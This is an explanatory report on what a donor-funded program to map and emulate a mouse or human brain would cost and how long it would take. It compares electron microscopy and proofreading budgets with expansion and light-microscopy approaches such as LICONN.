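# What a donor-funded brain emulation program would cost, and how soon it could deliver

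## What has to be paid for in mapping and emulating a brain

A connectome is a map of all the neurons (nerve cells) in a brain and the synapses, the junctions through which they pass signals to one another. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. An emulation needs a connectome, and nobody agrees on what one would cost for any brain much larger than an insect's. Published estimates for one mouse brain run from about $10 million to more than $20 billion, and estimates for a human brain differ by a similar factor. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about technology, and part from differences in what the estimates count.

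Some people concerned with risks from advanced AI are interested in these prices because they see emulation as what the essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes as "a way to scale trusted human cognition during a critical period". Others have hoped to carry human values into AI systems more directly. That was the physician Maximilian Schons's original motive, but he says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that he is now less certain of it, given how fast AI is moving.

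### Emulation and imitation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), the fullest recent survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal dynamics behind them, while an emulation matches the outputs by implementing those dynamics. An earlier version, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

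An imitation and an emulation differ in cost because they need different data. An imitation uses text, which is cheap to copy. An emulation needs measurements of nervous tissue, broadly of two kinds: recordings of neurons firing in a living animal, and a map of the brain's wiring. Researchers can obtain the map only by destroying the brain, so they have to make the recordings first if both are to describe the same individual. The project also has to pay for modelling, which turns the measurements into equations that a computer can run.

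"At a chosen level of detail" leaves a good deal open. Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. It must

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of single synapses;
- distinguish different types of cell;
- treat each neuron as at least a point that adds up its inputs and fires;
- run on the timescale of neurons' electrical spikes.

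To count as a whole brain, a model must include at least 95% of the neurons (90% in the earlier version) across 95% of the volume. A model can meet these criteria and still predict the animal's behaviour badly, since they only decide whether it is a candidate. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons calls an emulation biologically faithful only if it also has neurons modelled in several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. Two budgets for "an emulation of a mouse" can therefore cover quite different models, though both include the wiring map.

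### From tissue to wiring map

Mapping starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix it chemically to preserve its structure, and for electron microscopy they also stain it with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible. The main costs at this stage are skilled staff and trial runs. All later work depends on this one specimen, and computing cannot recover a membrane that the stain missed.

The wiring is also too fine for an ordinary microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres measure tens of nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres, so Schons puts the resolution needed at 10 to 20 nanometres in each direction. Electron microscopes can achieve that, but only at the surface of a sample or through a very thin slice of it. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to cut and image a sample. In the first,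 a machine slices the whole sample into sections a thousandth as thick as a hair and collects them on flexible tape, which then passes under the microscope. In the second, the microscope images the exposed face of a solid block, a machine removes the top layer, and the two steps are repeated.

Expansion microscopy instead enlarges the tissue. Researchers embed it in a gel that swells until details once too small for a light microscope become visible. Swelling by a factor of 20 in each direction multiplies the volume by 8,000, which turns a mouse brain of less than half a cubic centimetre into about three and a half litres of gel. Light microscopes can also detect fluorescent labels on particular proteins, whereas electron microscopy gives little information about molecules. Depending on the method, a program would have to pay at this step for either cutting machines and tape (the tape is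 expensive, according to Schons) or gels and labels.

Imaging comes next, and it takes microscope time, which can be measured in microscope-years. A microscope-year is the work one microscope does in a year of continuous running. Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated in 2023 that 20 electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in five years, or 100 microscope-years. From this point on, the project also has to pay to store the images for as long as anyone wants to keep them.

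Software then aligns millions of image tiles into a single volume, follows each neuron from one image to the next (segmentation), and marks the synapses. The programs are neural networks trained on hand-annotated examples to recognize cell membranes. The cost of this step is computing, and it has fallen a long way. Schons estimates that processing a mouse brain on 1,000 graphics processors would take 226 years with the methods of 2022, but one to two years with those of late 2025.

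Segmentation still makes mistakes, splitting one neuron into several pieces or merging pieces of different neurons into one. Finding and correcting these errors is called proofreading. People have so far done most of this last step by hand, so almost all of its cost is wages. A fruit fly neuron takes a proofreader 20 to 30 minutes, while a single complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons estimates that manual proofreading costs 50 times as much as tissue preparation, imaging and processing.

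### Brain sizes and data volumes

How much work each step takes depends on the animal. The table covers the five species that most research relevant to emulation has focused on.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Raw image data at 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*, adult) | ~300 | 0.002 (whole body) | ~2 terabytes |
| Zebrafish larva (5–7 days) | ~100,000 | 0.08 | ~80 terabytes |
| Fruit fly (adult) | ~140,000 | 0.04 | ~40 terabytes |
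| Mouse (adult) | ~70 million | 420–460 | ~0.5 exabytes (500,000 terabytes) |
| Human (adult) | ~86 billion | 1–1.5 million | ~1–1.4 zettabytes (1–1.4 billion terabytes) |

The neuron counts, volumes and data sizes for mouse and human come from the newer version of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The other three data sizes follow from the same arithmetic. Imaging divides the tissue into voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At 10 nanometres a side, 100,000 voxels fit along a millimetre and 10¹⁵ fit in a cubic millimetre. At one byte per voxel, every cubic millimetre of brain produces one petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes.

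The earlier version of the survey gave figures twice as large, about 1 exabyte for the mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for the human brain, probably because it allowed two bytes per voxel, as Zanichelli and colleagues did explicitly in their worm estimate. Storage budgets are directly comparable only if they assume the same number of bytes per voxel. Voxel size matters even more. At 15 nanometres a side, which Schons gives as typical, all the figures shrink by a factor of about 3.4. Compression can reduce storage much further, and recent AI-based methods have cut it by a factor of as much as 128.

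Even so, the uncompressed data for one human brain would fill a noticeable share of the world's data storage, which totaled between tens and hundreds of zettabytes in 2025, by the estimate Schons uses.

### Which connectomes exist

By late 2026 biologists had complete connectomes only for small animals. The first, in 1986, was a worm's, which researchers pieced together from several individuals. About ten more worm datasets have followed. Sea squirts and comb jellies also have complete connectomes, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome*. The connectome of a fruit fly larva's brain, with 3,000 neurons, came in 2023. An adult female fly's followed in 2024, with almost 140,000 neurons, according to MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*.

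Two fly connectomes published in 2026 cover both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. The Brain and Nerve Cord Connectome, or BANC, appeared in *Nature* on 8 June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on 3 September, maps the male fly's central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes this map as the largest whole-brain connectome to date. Reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, with AI doing the first pass.

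Several groups have imaged whole zebrafish larva brains at synaptic resolution, but Zanichelli and colleagues found reconstruction and proofreading still under way in 2025. Mammals are much further behind. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, around 0.2% of the whole, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. That is nearly as many neurons as in a fly's entire brain, but the mouse reconstruction is less complete. Proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of its neurons, and many fibres leave the cube because mouse neurons often run for several millimetres. Groups working on the mouse now aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

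The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre and comes from the temporal cortex. Jain and Lichtman put pieces of that size at one-millionth of a human brain. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 neurons in this piece and had fully proofread 104 of them by the 2025 survey.

### Why imaging and correction scale differently

The microscope time, storage and segmentation computing needed to map a brain depend on its volume rather than its number of neurons, because a microscope has to scan every voxel, whatever the voxel contains. Doubling the volume doubles all three.

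Brain volume and neuron count can differ between species by very different factors. According to the survey's summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly but 10,000 times the brain volume. Dividing the volumes in the table by the neuron counts gives about 300 cubic micrometres of brain per neuron in the fly and about 6,000 in the mouse. Imaging a mouse neuron therefore costs about twenty times as much as imaging a fly neuron on the same equipment, and imaging a human neuron costs roughly double the mouse figure. This means a fly project's price per neuron can't be applied to a mammal, even before adding the cost of correcting errors.

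Correction cost depends on the number of neurons and the length of their fibres, because a longer fibre gives the software more chances to lose it. Schons uses an error rate of 0.001% as an illustration, or one mistake in every 100,000 steps from one image to the next. If the sections are 30 nanometres thick, a fibre that runs half a millimetre, about the scale of a fly's brain, crosses about 17,000 of them and has 0.17 errors on average, so about 85% of such fibres have none. A fibre that runs one centimetre, as some do in larger brains, crosses 333,000 sections and has 3.3 errors on average, with a less than 4% chance of having none. Real errors tend to cluster where the tissue is damaged or the fibres are thinnest, so these figures are only a guide, but they explain how software that looks nearly perfect on a fly can leave most of the long fibres in a mouse in need of repair.

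The labour records are consistent with this. At 2,000 hours a year, the 44 years of work on the male fly connectome come to about half an hour per neuron, close to Schons's figure. He gives 40 hours for a complex mouse neuron, about 80 times as much, and a mouse has 500 times as many neurons. Simpler mouse neurons will take less time, so multiplying 80 by 500 would overstate the extra labour. Even so, wages will make up most of any cost estimate unless it assumes that software can do the correcting, in which case most of the cost will be for microscopes and computers.

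### First cost and marginal cost

There remains the question of how many brains a budget is meant to cover. The first cost is the price of the first brain mapped, including equipment and development. The marginal cost is the price of each further brain on the same equipment. As a rough formula, a program that maps *n* brains of one species spends

*F* + *n*(*aV* + *bNL*)

where *F* is the outlay on equipment and development, *V* the volume of the brain, *N* the number of neurons and *L* the average length of wiring per neuron. The factor *a* is the cost of preparing, imaging, storing and segmenting a unit of volume, and *b* is the cost of correcting a unit of length. The first cost is the whole sum with *n* set to one. The marginal cost is only the part in brackets.

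Schons's budget for mapping mouse brains puts upfront spending at $150–250 million and the marginal cost at $30–90 million per brain. It assumes very little proofreading and covers a five-year project with $50 million of microscopes, 1,000 graphics processors and employment costs of $150,000. A donor would pay $180–340 million for a single mouse brain, or an average of $45–115 million per brain for ten.

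Schons puts the cost below $50 million per mouse connectome, assuming the project produces several. His cost ranges allow that only near their low end. With $150 million upfront and $30 million per brain, the average cost falls below $50 million at the eighth brain, but at $90 million per brain it never does. A donor who funds the project before it has the equipment must also pay the upfront cost, unless another laboratory has already built what is needed and is willing to share it.

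## The estimate in the billions: electron microscopes and correction by hand

Schons's budget assumes that people will do very little of the correcting, while the estimates in the billions assume that they will do nearly all of it. The main source for those estimates is Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to the science magazine BlueSci, the plan draws on the opinions of 50 experts. Wellcome recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, but warned that correcting the wiring by hand, with the technology of the time, might take about 100,000 person-years.

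### The budget line by line

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapted Wellcome's figures into a budget for one mouse brain. Payne wrote it for E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a rival method that uses light microscopes, and so had some reason to stress the established method's cost. The table adds totals and the cost per neuron for each line, based on 70 million neurons.

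| Step | Cost | Duration | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years | $4 |
| Registration (aligning the images) and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years | $11 |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years | $100–300 |
| Total | $8.1–22.1 billion | 14–22 years, end to end | $116–316 |

The table puts proofreading at $7–21 billion, but Payne also gives it as $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14–30 billion. The lower range fits Wellcome's labour figure of 100,000 person-years somewhat better. It works out to $70,000–210,000 per person-year, which includes Schons's figure of $150,000 for employing someone. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites the same Wellcome report for a cost of $10 billion and a duration of about 15 years, both near the low end of the table.

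Payne estimates that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost. On these numbers, its share is 86% at the low end and 95% at the high end, and it passes 90% once proofreading costs about $10 billion.

Storage seems to be missing from the estimate. Payne, again citing Wellcome, says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, over three times the whole budget line for imaging. Much of that cost is avoidable. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) assumed a 2023 hard disk price of $11 per terabyte. At that price, disks for a million terabytes would cost about $11 million, before backups and upkeep. They also expect a large project to compress its images as they come off the microscopes, so it never has to hold all the raw data at once.

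### How the microscopes work

Electron microscopes come in two main types. A transmission microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice of tissue to a camera on the far side, so the slice must sit on a support that electrons can pass through. A scanning microscope moves a narrow beam across a surface and measures the electrons that come back, so it can also image the face of a solid block. In the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2*, Clay Reid of the Allen Institute in Seattle said that transmission is far cheaper.

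A single scanning beam is slow because it images one point at a time. Multi-beam machines run 61 beams side by side, and manufacturers now sell a version with 91. Transmission microscopes lose time because the stage holding the tissue has to move before each new picture. A newer design bends the beam to take nine pictures before the stage has to move again.

Cutting is hard too. At 40 nanometres per slice, a cubic millimetre yields 25,000 slices, and a mouse brain about 10 millimetres thick would yield 250,000. The diamond knives the Simons Foundation described were only 4 millimetres long, so technicians would first have to divide the brain into chunks, losing some tissue at every cut. Thin slices also fold and tear. A lost slice interrupts every fibre that ran through it, and somebody has to match the broken ends, which adds to the cost of proofreading. The physicist Winfried Denk said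 the process has to work "9,000 out of 9,000 times".

Speed is less of an obstacle. One automated machine can collect more than 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre in area. Collins and colleagues calculate that it would need 8.6 years for a mouse brain, so two machines could keep up with a five-year scan. Some groups hope to avoid ultrathin slices by cutting sections 100 to 10,000 nanometres thick, which are much easier to handle, and wearing them down with an ion beam between images.

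### Where 100 microscope-years comes from

The number of microscope-years that a scan needs, *T*, depends on the volume of the brain (*V*), the volume of one voxel (*v*) and the number of voxels a microscope records in a year (*R*):

*T* = *V* / (*vR*)

Collins and colleagues use 500 cubic millimetres for the volume of a mouse brain, slightly more than the figure in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. A typical voxel in recent work measures 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, or 640 cubic nanometres, so a cubic millimetre holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ voxels and the brain holds 7.8 × 10¹⁷. For Wellcome's 100 microscope-years (20 machines for five years) to be enough, each machine must record 7.8 × 10¹⁵ voxels a year. That is about 250 million a second, averaged over the year, including time lost to maintenance and faults. With voxels of 10 nanometres a side, 160 million a second would be enough.

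Collins and colleagues collected the speeds of three systems that had imaged, or could soon image, a cubic millimetre. The rates below follow from their figures.

| System | Price per microscope | Voxels per second | Microscope-years per mouse brain | Time with $100 million of microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues (2020), transmission | $250,000 | 17 million | 1,500 | 3.75 years |
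| Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024), 61-beam scanning | $4 million | 67 million | 438 | 17.5 years |
| Zheng and colleagues (2024), beam-bending transmission, projected | $500,000 | 134 million | about 200 | about 1 year |

Collins and colleagues give about 140 microscope-years for the last system, but they seem to assume that the microscopes run continuously. Zheng and colleagues projected that four microscopes running 65% of the time would image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. That is 148 microscope-days per cubic millimetre, or about 200 microscope-years for the brain.

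So Wellcome's figure is right only if the voxels are larger or the machines are about twice as fast as the best of these three. Such a speedup is plausible, since the projected rate in 2024 was eight times the rate achieved in 2020. With only a handful of microscopes, the same calculation gives many decades or even centuries, which matches how The New York Times (2025) described the task.

Microscope-years are a poor guide to cost, however, because the multi-beam machine does the work of more than three of Yin's microscopes but costs as much as 16. Microscopes are also only part of the cost of imaging. Collins and colleagues think a facility with hundreds of electron microscopes would probably cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars to build and maintain, which puts Payne's $300 million near the bottom of their range. But even if imaging cost $1 billion, Payne's total budget would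 rise by less than a tenth.

### The labour, and who expects to pay for it

Proofreading the first adult fly brain took an estimated 33 person-years, shared among 287 researchers and some volunteers, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years for the mouse brain is about 3,000 times as much labour for 500 times as many neurons. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is nearly three hours per neuron, about six times the fly's 28 minutes. Finishing in 7 to 15 years would take roughly 7,000 to 14,000 people working full time.

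Three hours is also far below the 40 hours that Schons gives for a complex mouse neuron. If every neuron took 40 hours, the labour would come to 1.4 million person-years and cost nearly $100 billion, even at $70,000 per person-year. Wellcome's figure can therefore hold only if most neurons are much simpler or proofreaders leave many errors uncorrected, so the cost could exceed even this high estimate.

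Some of the people who build electron microscopy pipelines have given a much lower estimate. In *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), Abbott, Bock and colleagues argued for a whole mouse connectome and expected it to cost "hundreds of millions of dollars", with later ones "vastly less expensive". The 25 authors included Denk and Reid, as well as Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, Sebastian Seung of Princeton and Viren Jain of Google. They listed as obstacles staining nearly a cubic centimetre of brain evenly, cutting it without loss, running enough microscopes in parallel and scaling up the computing, but did not mention the need for thousands of proofreaders. Jain told the Simons Foundation that the algorithms should be ready by the time the biologists had data for them.

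Without proofreading, Payne's version of the Wellcome budget comes to $1.1 billion, not far above what Abbott and colleagues expected. Both estimates assume the same kind of microscope, so most of the gap between them comes from different assumptions about software. Wellcome concluded that manual proofreading "must be reduced" and called for investment in the technology first, rather than recommending paying for 100,000 person-years of labour. If better software cut that labour by a factor of ten, the total would fall to $1.8–3.2 billion. The processing estimate is probably out of date too, given how much Schons thinks segmentation has sped up since 2022.

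### The case for the established method

Collins and colleagues, who are optimistic about light microscopy, wrote in 2024 that electron microscopy was the only technique to have produced complete whole-brain connectomes. Human experts have also checked the largest of these maps. A donor who wants a finished connectome and cares little about the price therefore has good reason to start with electron microscopy.

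Abbott and colleagues also argued that a mouse connectome would be useful. About half of the cells reconstructed in a partial fly connectome of 25,000 neurons had been unknown, despite long study of fly cell types by other means, and more than 40 papers had already reported new findings from fly connectomes. Abbott's group expected a mouse connectome to provide a full census of cell types and the exact targets of every long fibre. Comparing several mice might show how wiring stores experience and how it goes wrong in models of autism or schizophrenia. The group also hoped a mouse connectome would help engineers design AI systems that learn from few examples and use little energy.

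The record covers only small brains, though. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons as the largest brain that has been completely mapped, and even the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is still mostly uncorrected. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, thinks mouse wiring may in some ways be easier to follow than a fly's. He compared the fly's fibres to a cotton ball and the mouse's to a bundle of electrical cables. But judging by the hours proofreaders spend, the greater length of mouse fibres outweighs this advantage.

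### What public funders have committed

The largest public effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, a program of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It began in 2023 with 11 grants, which NIH projected would total $150 million over five years. Five grants fund electron microscopy of the mouse brain. Some of the others fund scanners for human and monkey brains and methods that label neurons with DNA barcodes. The projected $150 million is less than 2% of the low end of Payne's total.

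In *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, a call for proposals from May 2026, NIH anticipates a ten-year program. The first five years, to 2028, are for developing the technology, which NIH expects to make brain-wide mapping possible in the second five, to 2033, if not earlier. The technology must trace connections between individual cells at the level of synapses in the mouse, but only the fibres that run between regions in humans and other primates. The program would therefore not supply the synaptic map that a human emulation needs.

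One of the biggest grants went to a team led by Harvard, with Google contributing computing and analysis at its own expense. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) describes a five-year, $33 million project to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of the hippocampal formation, a region involved in memory and navigation. The images would fill about 25,000 terabytes. Scaled up to the whole brain's 500 cubic millimetres, the budget would come to $1.1–1.7 billion. That estimate includes development that a later project would not have to repeat, but leaves out Google's contribution. At Wellcome's rate, proofreading 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of the brain, would take 2,000 person-years. At $70,000 per person-year, this would cost $140 million, over four times the project's entire budget, so the project can only succeed if the software improves.

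In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled this grant and a smaller connectomics grant at Harvard as part of a wider withdrawal of the university's federal funding, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard offered temporary support, and the team looked into moving the grant to another institution. The funding seems to have continued or resumed, since award records collected by ConductScience list $3.7 million and $1.1 million for the two projects in fiscal year 2025.

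Nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution, although some announcements could leave that impression. For example, the Harvard MCB news item *Jeff Lichtman Awarded NIH BRAIN Initiative Grant to Map Entire Mouse Brain* is about the hippocampus project. That grant is for mapping 10 cubic millimetres, and the whole brain is 50 times larger, according to the grant's abstract in NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) still described the mouse work as mapping a portion of the brain.

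A second large centre, at the Allen Institute, received $5.6 million in fiscal year 2024, under a grant that runs until August 2028, for a pipeline meant to scale to the whole mouse brain. In Britain, Wellcome followed its report with a 2024 grant to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes the aim as obtaining the structure of complete vertebrate and mammalian brains.

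The 2026 NIH call offers about $10 million in its first year for three to six new projects, none longer than three years. The earliest can start in April 2027, so some of the technology meant for the first phase may not be finished until 2030.

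## The estimate in the tens or hundreds of millions: expanded tissue and light microscopes

The lowest published estimates for a mouse brain run from about $10 million to a few hundred million. They assume that light microscopes will replace electron microscopes and that people will correct very little of the wiring by hand. Supporters link the two because light microscopes can pick up coloured labels that make neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Most of the savings come from reducing this manual work, since imaging makes up less than 4% of Payne's electron microscopy budget.

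### Swelling the tissue

A conventional light microscope blurs together anything closer than 200 to 300 nanometres, and its resolution is several times worse in depth. A 2025 review, *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues*, describes how expansion microscopy gets around this limit. Technicians preserve the tissue, attach chemical anchors to its molecules or to fluorescent labels, and soak it in a solution that sets into a dense, water-absorbing gel, which the anchors bind to. Enzymes or harsh chemicals then loosen the tissue's own structure so that it can stretch. In water, the gel swells four to five times in every direction and moves the anchored molecules or labels apart. A microscope can then distinguish details that were originally about 70 nanometres apart.

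That is still too coarse for the thinnest fibres, so researchers have learned to swell the tissue twice. A team from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google did this to expand pieces of mouse brain about 16-fold (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025, *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*). Their method is called LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. They pumped a fixative containing one of the gel's ingredients through the mouse's blood vessels, then cut the brain into slices 50 micrometres thick. After anchoring the proteins and setting the first gel, they heated the sample in detergent at 95°C for 100 minutes and let it swell about fourfold in water. A second gel, which doesn't swell, held the sample at its new size. A third gel then set throughout it and stretched it about fourfold again. The team neutralized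 leftover reactive groups after each gel had set, because gels that bond to one another expand less faithfully. Finally, they added a dye that binds to almost every kind of protein, making all the cells visible at once.

Their microscope could resolve about 280 nanometres sideways and 730 nanometres in depth. Because the tissue was expanded, this corresponds to about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue. Another protocol has expanded tissue 24-fold, which would let the same lens resolve about 12 and 30 nanometres.

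### What light shows about molecules

In an electron microscope image, a synapse is a dark thickening between two membranes. Its shape partly indicates its type, but the image doesn't show which receptors it contains. In expanded tissue, researchers can attach fluorescent antibodies to particular proteins and see where they are. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled one protein found on the sending side of synapses, another on the receiving side of excitatory synapses, and a third on the receiving side of inhibitory ones. An emulation has to distinguish the two types because an excitatory signal makes the next neuron more likely to fire and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. On the 11 dendrites (the branches that receive signals) that the team examined, 90% of the synapses were excitatory and 10% inhibitory.

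Antibodies can also identify cell types and reveal gap junctions, the channels through which some cells pass electrical signals directly. Most connectomes leave these out because electron microscopes need especially high resolution to detect them reliably. Tavakoli and colleagues mapped gap junctions between astrocytes, which are support cells, but an emulation would also need the ones between neurons.

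Each extra label takes up microscope time, so the team trained a neural network to predict the locations of two of the synaptic proteins from the general protein stain alone. It scored 0.92 at detecting whole excitatory synapses, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and false detections lower the score. Inhibitory synapses stand out less in the general stain, so they still need labels for now.

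### How well LICONN traces neurons

The largest block that Tavakoli and colleagues analysed came from a region of mouse cortex that processes touch. It measured 396 × 109 × 22 micrometres, or 0.00095 cubic millimetres. They imaged it as 132 overlapping tiles in 6.5 hours, at an average of 17 million voxels a second.

To test whether people could follow axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals away) in such images, the team used mice in which a few neurons produce a green fluorescent protein. Two people traced axons without seeing the green signal, and the team then checked the path they agreed on against that signal. The tracers made one error in 37 stretches of axon totalling 880 micrometres, or 1.1 errors per millimetre. One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the stretches averaged only 24 micrometres. If the rate held over a one-centimetre axon, there would be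 about 11 errors.

Spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites that receive most excitatory signals, were harder to trace because their necks are among the thinnest structures in the brain. An expert could trace 93% of the spines in the cortical block back to a dendrite. About 90% of the synapses on the dendrites that the team examined were on spine heads. If both shares hold elsewhere, roughly 6% of the synapses on similar cells could not be traced to a dendrite.

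For automatic tracing, the team used flood-filling networks, a type of segmentation software developed for electron microscopy. They ran it on a smaller block from the hippocampus and checked the result against 99 fibres that people had traced. They deliberately kept the first pass cautious, and it produced 413 splits and no false mergers. A second program joined the fragments and reduced the splits to 31. The share of correctly reconstructed steps along the fibres rose from 80.1% to 92.8%. People then proofread the whole block, which raised the share to 95.6%. After that, none of the 99 fibres had a break in an axon or the trunk of a dendrite, and most of the remaining errors involved spines.

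Tavakoli and colleagues consider the automatic result comparable to the best from electron microscopy. So images from light microscopes are now good enough for existing tracing software, but the traces still need proofreading. The proofread block was about one six-millionth of a mouse brain.

### From a speck to a whole brain

At 6.5 hours per block, a microscope running all year would image about 1,350 blocks:

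1,350 × 0.00095 mm³ ≈ 1.3 mm³ per microscope-year

A mouse brain of 420 to 500 cubic millimetres would therefore take about 330 to 390 microscope-years to image. That is slightly less than the 438 microscope-years that Collins and colleagues calculated for a 61-beam electron microscope costing $4 million. The electron microscope records about four times as many voxels a second, but each LICONN voxel covers nearly five times as much tissue.

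To finish in five years, a project would need up to 78 of these light microscopes. At an illustrative price of $500,000 each, 78 would cost $39 million. The 6.5 hours covered only the general protein stain, so adding molecular labels would require more microscopes or more time.

LICONN used a spinning-disc confocal microscope, which scans the sample with about 300 points of light at once. A light-sheet microscope can be faster because it illuminates a whole plane from the side and photographs it all at once. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* (Glaser, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a light-sheet microscope called ExA-SPIM, developed mainly at the Allen Institute. It records up to 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate. It has a 151-megapixel camera and a lens from the electronics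 industry, where similar lenses are used to inspect flat-panel displays for defects. It can cover a mouse brain expanded threefold in 15 tiles, whereas a conventional light-sheet microscope would need more than 400.

Glaser and colleagues describe the lens and camera as mass-produced and cost-effective. Payne cites their microscope to support the claim that light-sheet imaging of expanded tissue can match electron microscopy's resolution and throughput at a tenth of the cost.

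If a machine could read LICONN's voxels 56 times as fast, imaging a mouse brain would take six or seven microscope-years, so seven machines could finish in one year. But nobody has demonstrated LICONN at scale with a microscope that fast, and ExA-SPIM as built is unsuitable because it resolves only 1.5 micrometres sideways and 3 in depth. Fourfold expansion improves that to 375 and 750 nanometres, which is enough to follow a few labelled neurons against a dark background. A connectome requires every axon to be visible, however, and axons can be thinner than 100 nanometres. Even with 24-fold expansion, the sideways resolution would be about 63 nanometres. Matching LICONN's 20 nanometres would take 75-fold expansion, which would turn a mouse brain into more than 200 litres of gel. The speeds are also not fully comparable, because ExA-SPIM's 946 million is the camera's top rate, whereas LICONN's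 17 million includes the time spent moving the sample and imaging overlaps.

Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because of its resolution. They put its speed at 50 cubic centimetres of gel a day, so one machine could scan a mouse brain expanded 16-fold to about two litres in six weeks, but in voxels of roughly 63 × 63 × 156 nanometres.

Such images would be useful if a connectome could be built without tracing the outline of every fibre. In Carboncopies' *Episode 4*, Adam Marblestone, who has promoted optical connectomics for years, argued that telling synapses apart does not require the 5 to 10 nanometre resolution of electron microscopy. If each neuron also carried a protein barcode, software could match its fragments by barcode and rely less on their shape. Collins and colleagues found little evidence on how much this would reduce the resolution needed and recommended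 measuring it.

### Electron and light methods compared

Collins and colleagues estimated how quickly $100 million worth of microscopes could image a mouse brain. For light microscopy, they used the speeds of three existing light-sheet microscopes to calculate how quickly each could image expanded tissue. None of the three had imaged tissue expanded as much as Collins and colleagues assumed.

They treated voxel size as a stand-in for resolution, and assumed that software could trace neurons in images with voxels smaller than 18 nanometres a side, or 13 × 13 × 46 nanometres. They also assumed that staining would be bright, that there would be little distortion or damage, and that image processing would be ready in time.

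| Light-sheet microscope | Assumed expansion | Price per microscope | Voxel size in original tissue (nm) | Microscope-years per mouse brain | Time with $100 million of microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | 4.5-fold | $300,000 | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | 4.7 | 5 days |
| Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) | 24-fold | $120,000 | 17.7 × 17.7 × 17.7 | 227 | 100 days |
| Prince and colleagues (2024) | 24-fold | $104,000 | 17.7 × 17.7 × 17.7 | 155 | 59 days |

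The fastest electron microscopes would need about a year for the same money. Wang's apparent 70-fold speed advantage over them is probably illusory, because the camera's very small voxels can't restore detail that the lens has already blurred. According to the review of nanoscale imaging, expanding tissue four to five times gives a resolution of about 70 nanometres, more than three times coarser than LICONN's sideways resolution. In Wang's own test, which used twofold expansion, the team took ten days to image the part of a mouse's brain that processes smell, but could not reconstruct some of the dendrites and synapses.

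If Wang's microscope had to image tissue expanded 16-fold, as in LICONN, the gel would have 45 times the volume that Collins and colleagues assumed. One microscope would need about 210 years, and $100 million worth of microscopes would need nearly eight months. That is only about 1.5 times as fast as electron microscopy. Larger voxels would speed up the imaging, but microscopes of this type illuminate only a small area at a time.

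The other two designs are better. An image can't show details finer than about two voxels, so their resolution would be about 35 nanometres at best, in the same range as LICONN's. For the same money, they would be roughly four to six times as fast as the best electron microscopes. That saving is worthwhile, but smaller than Payne's factor of ten.

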